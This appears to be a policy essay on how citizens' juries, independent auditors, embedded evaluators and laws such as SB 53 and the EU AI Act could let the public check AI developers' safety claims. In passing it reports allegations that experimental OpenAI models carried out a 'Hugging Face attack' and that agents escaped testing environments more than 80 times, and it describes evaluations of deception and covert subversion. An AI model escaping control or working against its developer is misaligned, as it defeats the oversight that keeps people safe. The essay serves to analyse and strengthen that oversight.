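Anthropic used a different method when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to gather principles for AI from about 1,000 people, as Tech Policy Press describes. Participants proposed statements and voted on them online, without the briefings and expert panels of a minipublic. Anthropic trained a research model on the result and later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the written principles behind Claude 3. The public therefore had some influence on how a model behaves, but no part in checking Anthropic's claims about the model's dangers.

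### Assemblies outside the industry

From September to December 2024, a jury of 24 people in Ireland studied AI in healthcare. IPPOSI, a body that brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, convened it. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), the jury made 25 recommendations, calling for strong legislation and for AI that always works alongside humans.

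The EPFL AI Center organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva and the Demoscan association, according to the centre's *AI, good servant, bad master*. The assembly's 40 members made 20 proposals, which centred on privacy, transparency and human control. The centre says it produces independent knowledge about AI, but as an AI research centre it has some stake in the subject, even though it does not sell a chatbot.

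*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's Consumer AI Act, with control groups of 273 and 67. The Act covers algorithms that make predictions about people, for instance in healthcare or housing, but not models like Claude.

These groups considered what people want from AI and which rules should apply to it, and governments were free to ignore their answers. Judging by their topics and recommendations, none of the groups examined a developer's claim about a dangerous capability.

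Ireland may eventually hold an official citizens' assembly on AI. A parliamentary committee on AI included the idea among the 85 recommendations in its first report (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*) and repeated it in its second. In June 2026, the committee's vice-chair was still urging the government to set up an assembly (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*).

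Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes an assembly to consider how fast the most advanced AI should develop. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The question suits a citizens' assembly because it is largely about acceptable risk, but members would still need someone to tell them how dangerous the newest models are.

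### Minipublics as trusted proxies

Even a good minipublic directly informs only the people who take part. In *Two Trust-Based Uses of Minipublics in Democratic Systems* (2012), the political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren explained how it could help everyone else. Citizens don't have time to study most of the issues that affect them, so they have to trust someone. Participants chosen by lot have had time to study the issue. They usually have no votes to win or products to sell, and as a group their interests are close to the public's. If they examine a claim and accept it, an outsider has some reason to accept it too. MacKenzie and Warren call a minipublic in this role a trusted information proxy.

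They also thought a minipublic could guide officials on new issues before most people have formed an opinion. This could be useful for AI, since most Americans don't yet have a view of Anthropic.

Warren developed the argument with the political scientist John Gastil in *Can deliberative minipublics address the cognitive challenges of democratic citizenship?* (2015). They cautioned that proxies help citizens use their limited attention well but can't close the gap between what citizens know and what complex societies demand of them.

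The argument works better for acceptable risk than for technical facts. If 24 people who share a citizen's interests study the risks of AI and decide that a one in 10,000 chance of disaster is too high, she learns something about what she would probably think if she studied the risks herself. But if they conclude that Opus 5.5 can't replace a virologist, their shared interests give her no reason to think they are right.

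Some evidence suggests that outsiders trust minipublics. In 2004 an assembly of 160 randomly selected citizens proposed a new voting system for British Columbia, Canada. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% voted for it, just short of the 60% needed. The political scientist Fred Cutler and colleagues surveyed voters during the campaign and found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal, even if they knew little about the voting system. By a second referendum in 2009, support had fallen to 39%. Voters may have forgotten the assembly by then, but the campaign and the question had also changed.

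Oregon has used panels of about two dozen citizens to study proposals on the ballot, and it prints their findings in a pamphlet sent to voters. In *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*, Gastil and colleagues found that reading a panel's statement reduced support for longer prison sentences, which the panel had opposed. But the arguments might have convinced readers regardless of who wrote them. Researchers could isolate the effect of trust in the panel by showing people the same statement and varying only its stated source.

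In survey experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland, people were very reluctant to let minipublics make decisions on their own, and most wanted them to supplement elected government. Minipublics can still serve as proxies, because a proxy only has to inform people, but their findings have to reach the public. Oregon sends its panels' findings to voters by post, whereas few Americans are likely to have heard of the Stanford forums.

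### Dependence on the experts who brief them

Participants in a minipublic, such as a citizens' jury, know little about AI except what their briefers tell them, so whoever chooses the briefers may determine the result. If the jury took Anthropic's safety claims on trust, a citizen who relies on the jury instead of the company gains no independent check on those claims.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans to choose three "constitutions", documents setting out the values that guide a model. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of them. Before choosing, members would have a three-month briefing based on materials compiled by AI experts in government and industry. AI companies would therefore help supply both the documents under consideration and the information members used to judge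 them.

Defenders of minipublics might reply that participants can hear experts who disagree, ask follow-up questions and request their own witnesses. Goldman's test of how well experts argue against their rivals requires a debate, and a minipublic can stage one. For example, a jury could have questioned both Anthropic and METR about the February report on automated AI research, and seen whether Anthropic could answer METR's criticism.

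Organisers can also publish the briefing materials, the witness list and recordings of the expert sessions. Outsiders could then see whether the organisers had left out an important critic, and whether the jurors could explain their conclusion to someone who hadn't attended. This evidence of the jury's trustworthiness is easier to check than its members' good intentions.

The reply is convincing when independent experts have examined the evidence and disagree about it. If a jury had to decide whether Opus 5.5 falls below the CB-2 threshold, five virologists who had all read the same system card would give it little more than one company's evidence. The jury would need evidence from someone who had tested the model independently, such as a professional auditor. Some of that evidence would be too dangerous to show to randomly selected jurors, who would have to rely on a vetted specialist's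 account of it.

### Experiments on transparency and trust

Developers could publish more for everyone to read instead of relying on minipublics. Experiments can test whether this openness makes the public trust developers more, regardless of how it affects experts' work.

Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a Dutch researcher in public administration, gave people different amounts of information about a local council's discussion of air pollution. In *Transparency of Public Decision-Making* (2010), he reported that people who read the fuller minutes thought the council less competent than people who read none. Those who read restricted minutes thought it less honest. In *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), he and his colleagues reported experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea in which transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust.

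The political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and her colleagues found a more positive effect in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014). Their participants read descriptions of how representatives in a school had made a decision. Transparency made people more willing to accept the procedure, and carefully justifying a decision made in private usually worked as well as opening the meetings. Open meetings did better only when the discussion came close to a deliberative ideal.

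A system card resembles that kind of justification, because a developer writes it to explain a decision already made in private. The Swedish result suggests that a careful explanation could win acceptance without giving anyone a way to check it. But people may react differently when lives are at stake. In another experiment, reported in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), de Fine Licht found that transparency had a less favourable effect when decisions involved trade-offs with human life and well-being.

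In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen tested how transparency about algorithms affects trust. Participants read about a refused visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm's decision did more for trust than making the algorithm available for inspection, although the effects differed between the two scenarios. If safety claims work similarly, explaining how test results led to a developer's conclusion about safety would do more for public trust than publishing more results.

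Disclosure can also reduce trust. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which people who admitted using AI in their work were trusted less than people who said nothing. Trust fell further when someone else exposed them. These experiments concern people who use AI, not companies that document it, but developers face a similar choice. Anthropic might have kept more trust by never mentioning its missing biology filters, provided that nobody else found out.

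### When more information lowers trust

A fall in trust is a correction if people had trusted an institution more than it deserved. In Grimmelikhuijsen's experiment, readers who thought less of the councillors after seeing the minutes were right if the councillors had argued badly, but wrong if the councillors had argued well and the readers mistook ordinary disagreement for incompetence. A change in average trust can't show which happened, because it doesn't measure how competent the council was.

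Suppose people read about two developers, one with strong evidence for its safety claim and the other with weak evidence. After reading only a summary, they rate their trust in each at 6 out of 10. After reading the full evidence, they give 7 to the developer with strong evidence and 3 to the other. They can now tell the two developers apart, as calibrated trust requires. But average trust has fallen from 6 to 5, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that transparency reduces trust.

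If both ratings had fallen to 5, the information would have made people more suspicious but no better at telling the developers apart. That might still be an improvement if they had overrated both developers. Either fall would be bad for a company that wants customers. A government that wants people to be well protected should care more about the gap between the ratings than about their average.

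Researchers could test whether citizens' juries can scrutinise safety claims by preparing two versions of the evidence for a real claim, one sound and one with a serious flaw, such as a test that was too easy for its result to mean much. Independent specialists would first have to agree on the flaw. The researchers would then randomly assign each version to several juries, which could question experts, but nobody would point out the flaw unprompted. If the juries accepted both versions equally often, outsiders would have no reason to treat a jury's approval as evidence that a claim was true.

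## Can independent checks give the public good reason to trust?

No one outside Anthropic, including a citizens' jury, can judge the claim that Opus 5.5 falls below CB-2 without evidence from someone who has tested the model independently. An intermediary is a person or body, such as an auditor, regulator or journalist, that checks claims on the public's behalf. In the autumn of 2026, AI developers promised to give more intermediaries access. How much this helps depends on the terms, because an intermediary that sees only what the developer selects, or can't report what it finds, may give the public no further reason to believe a claim.

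### Five conditions for a useful check

To check a safety claim, an intermediary needs access to whatever would reveal that it is false, such as the unprotected model or the company's records. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR saw far more than the public did, but all of it came from Anthropic, so METR could have missed a problem it didn't know to ask about. When the intermediary gets access also matters. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

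It also needs competence in the relevant subject, and enough people and time to use it. METR's skill at measuring how well models work on their own doesn't qualify it to judge a virus design. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI for a total of six days. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have worse judgment than human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

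The third condition is independence, which means the intermediary's income and future work don't depend on a favourable result. The intermediary must also be free to publish bad news and to say what the developer wouldn't let it see. Finally, a failed check must have consequences, so somebody needs the power to fine the developer, delay a release or withdraw a model.

The first four conditions determine how much a clean report is worth. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 20% chance that a safety claim is false, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the claim is false, she will hear about it only if the auditor sees the relevant evidence, understands it, is willing to report it and is allowed to. If each of these steps has an 80% chance of success, the bad news reaches her with a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. After a clean report, the chance that the claim is false is still

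(0.2 × 0.59) ÷ (0.2 × 0.59 + 0.8) ≈ 0.13.

An auditor that is fairly good in every respect therefore reduces her doubt only from 20% to 13%. If the developer can veto publication and always blocks bad reports, a clean report leaves her doubt at 20%, however skilled the auditor is.

Consequences give the developer a reason to avoid bad findings, so fewer of its claims should be false, even though the reports themselves are no more accurate.

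### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on auditors' independence comes from pollution audits of factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose a client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

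Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd if pollution levels follow a bell curve. The dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator, made the largest cuts.

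Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests the improvement came from the incentives, not from choosing more honest auditors. But the researchers changed several features together, so the trial doesn't show exactly how much random assignment contributed compared with central payment or repeat measurements.

The regulator had approved the changes and joined the study team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. In 2015 Gujarat made random assignment part of its regular audit scheme.

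AI developers choose their own evaluators, and some pay them. An evaluator that takes no money still needs the developer's permission to test again, so it has some reason to avoid offending the developer. Nobody routinely repeats the evaluator's tests.

The comparison could make AI evaluators look worse than they are. The Gujarat auditors depended on fees from the plants, whereas METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026 and has publicly criticised a developer that gave it access. AI evaluations are also harder to repeat. The engineers in Gujarat could get the true reading with a probe in the chimney, but no instrument measures whether a model could replace a weapons expert, so two honest teams might disagree.

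A regulator could copy the Gujarat scheme by collecting a levy from developers, assigning evaluators to them at random and paying a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. Random assignment would achieve less than it did in Gujarat as long as only a handful of organisations can do the work, because each developer would keep getting the same few evaluators.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

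In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's earlier work with both companies as informal pilots and calls for formal arrangements with commitments on access.

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also named Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats and has expertise that METR lacks. If SecureBio tested a model without safeguards and published its own view on CB-2, the public would have a second opinion on the claim for the first time.

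Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. However, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it would lose more than an evaluation fee if Anthropic ended the relationship. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profit organisations that would use their own funding.

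Freedom to publish has been the hardest term to settle. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking, on 5 October, strict control over publication. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before draw their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones.

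Anthropic's reason for the stricter rule is that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work. That would justify letting Anthropic comment on a draft and correct errors, but not a right of approval, which would allow the company to block an accurate but unwelcome report. Until a new evaluator has earned the right to publish without approval, a favourable report from it gives the public less reason for trust than the same report from METR.

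### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They will mostly examine alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and the systems meant to detect misbehaviour.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Lasts six weeks, with no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
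| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Lasts four months, with restrictions on publishing what staff say |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success, and the monitoring of models | Covers only that run in the first phase of the alignment assessment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings |

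None of these projects covers biological weapons, so OpenAI's claims about them will be no easier to believe afterwards.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, with access to a few models and their unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Altman had promised employee-level access, but Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

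Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish the results. This is a serious gap, because experimental models carried out the Hugging Face attack. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will read them. But the public will have to trust that committee to act.

Transluce will at least publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Such disclosure lets readers discount a clean report from an assessor who never saw the relevant logs, which they would otherwise believe too readily. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information and can make similar requests of Apollo, but Apollo says that OpenAI can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable.

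Staff often know about undocumented problems. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that assessors may speak freely only to approved employees and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and it expects to deepen the arrangements.

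*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole, since an early report would help attackers. It is harder to defend when an assessor finds weak evidence for a safety claim, because the company could release the model in the meantime.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He describes Goodfire's role as close to contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but also that it might have a reason to please a wealthy potential buyer.

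### Levels of assurance

The phrase "independently assessed" could describe a week of testing or a year of unrestricted investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. At the lowest level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the developer's conduct, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

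The levels rise with how much the auditor can establish without taking the developer's word for it. Transluce's pilot seems to belong near the bottom, because it lasts six weeks and OpenAI controls what Transluce sees. Even a skilled auditor can reach a firm conclusion about the evidence it sees and still be unable to say whether the company left something out.

A published level would let citizens compare audits without understanding them, much as a hygiene rating helps diners compare restaurants. But someone other than the developer would have to award it, because a level the developer chose would be just another of its own safety claims. A high level for one part of a company's work could also lead people to trust the rest without good reason. For example, a thorough audit of OpenAI's monitoring would not show whether Astra can help someone make a virus.

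One way to limit this confusion is for evaluators to try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer, as Apollo proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Readers can then see which claims an evaluator examined and which it did not. Apollo's own work at OpenAI covers four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer and that models have not attempted to do so during internal use. Apollo also warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence the developer's decisions.

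### The White House accord and government tests

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a one-page voluntary agreement, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, to have an internal team check these controls, to work with an external auditor or evaluator, and to make a board committee responsible for oversight.

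The accord's requirement for an outside check is weaker than it looks. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as calling for an external auditor to assess whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it designed a filter to block the wrong things, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter worked as intended.

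Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore pick an evaluator whose methods suit it. The evaluator reports to the board committee, which is supposed to ensure that the company fixes any problems. A determined committee could do a lot with a bad report, but the accord has no penalty for a committee that does nothing. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops.

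Government bodies already test some models. In late 2024 the British and American AI institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and published their results. Public institutes don't depend on developers for income, and they can draw on classified weapons information that private evaluators may not lawfully hold. For a claim such as CB-2, they may be the most competent checkers available.

But the institutes test companies' models by agreement, and neither can block a release. Governments also have their own interests in attracting investment and keeping up with other countries. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was not publishing its rules for these models. A citizen who hears that a model has passed such a review can't find out what it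 had to do to pass.

### Laws in force and laws to come

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

This gives the public a reason to trust that a large developer isn't simply lying, though a fine of $1 million is small compared with the income from a successful model. It gives the public much less protection against mistakes. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so if Anthropic has honestly misjudged CB-2, it has probably broken no rule. SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to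 use any.

SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers if their job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. This could be its most useful provision, because an employee may know exactly which document an auditor should request. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to outside evaluators.

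According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell embedded evaluators less, and the evaluators won't know what they have missed.

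On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped.

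An attorney general has powers that embedded evaluators lack, including the power to issue subpoenas. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Yet according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public might not have learned this number if OpenAI had been free to ignore the office's questions.

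These are one side's allegations, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has worked constructively with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its conduct and give up profits from the practices he objects to, which could cost it far more than the fines in SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, has also opened an investigation of the AI industry. The investigation could eventually produce evidence or penalties, but the public can't yet use it to judge whether a particular claim is true.

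The European Union's AI Act comes closest to meeting the conditions on access and consequences. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models, request access to their source code, and evaluate them itself or through independent experts it appoints. If it finds a serious risk, it can restrict the model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

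As in the Gujarat trial, the developer doesn't choose the experts the Commission appoints. However, the Commission can evaluate a model only if the documents it has received are insufficient or it is investigating a risk to the whole Union, so these evaluations are not routine. An accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for routine external evaluation of the riskiest models. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, which limits what it can tell the public.

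New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It will also create an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. The scrutiny it promises is not yet in place, and neither is the fuller access that Transluce expects to negotiate with OpenAI in early 2027.

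### Who checks the auditor?

An intermediary doesn't remove the need for trust. A citizen who can't judge Anthropic's biology can't judge SecureBio's either, so she has to trust SecureBio. If someone else checks SecureBio, she has to trust that checker too, and so on without end.

An auditor's check still helps if the auditor's interests differ from the developer's. When Anthropic alone vouches for a claim, its error or dishonesty is enough to mislead a member of the public. If an auditor with nothing to gain from the release has examined the same evidence, she will be misled only if both are wrong or dishonest. She can also apply Goldman's test of interests to the auditor by finding out who pays it and who chose it.

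Several checkers are better than one if they fail independently. If two auditors like the one described earlier each have a 41% chance of exposing a false claim, and their failures are independent, both miss it about 35% of the time. Two clean reports then reduce the citizen's doubt from 20% to 8%, compared with 13% for one. The gain disappears if both auditors rely on the same documents, chosen by the developer. OpenAI's four assessors offer less of this protection than four auditors checking the same claim would, because they mostly examine different things.

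Checking the checkers takes less work than the original checks. If an inspector repeats one audit in five, chosen at random, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping detection. That is a strong deterrent if discovery would end the auditor's business. A third body could check the inspector with even less work. Each level can make cheating at the level below riskier, though none is beyond doubt.

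The US tightened its rules for financial auditors after the energy company Enron, which had been hiding debts, collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other services to the company. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect auditors, funded by a levy on listed companies. Companies still pay their own auditors, so the conflict of interest remains, but the board now reviews samples of the auditors' work and can bar them from the profession.

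The regress of trust is a real problem when the auditor shares the developer's interests. Passengers gained little from delegated certification when Boeing's employees helped certify its aircraft. Capture can also happen without payment. AI evaluation is a small field whose members move between evaluators and developers, and evaluators may soften their findings to protect a future job or to be invited back. OpenAI's rules for assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosures and waiting periods for departing assessors, which should help if the periods are long enough.

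Secrecy has the same effect. If a developer announces that an auditor has approved its model but nobody may read the audit, the announcement is another safety claim that citizens cannot check. An auditor that has to keep details about weapons secret can still publish its verdict, the terms of the audit and a description of what it could not examine.

A citizen can also look at what happens to an evaluator after it reports bad news. In Gujarat, auditors expected to lose clients if they reported honestly. METR publicly found part of Anthropic's February report inadequate, and in October Anthropic gave it deeper access. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR less than three months after METR helped publish an unflattering account of the Hugging Face attack. So far, METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of its criticism, but both companies were under heavy public pressure at the time, so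 their behaviour in a quieter year would be better evidence.
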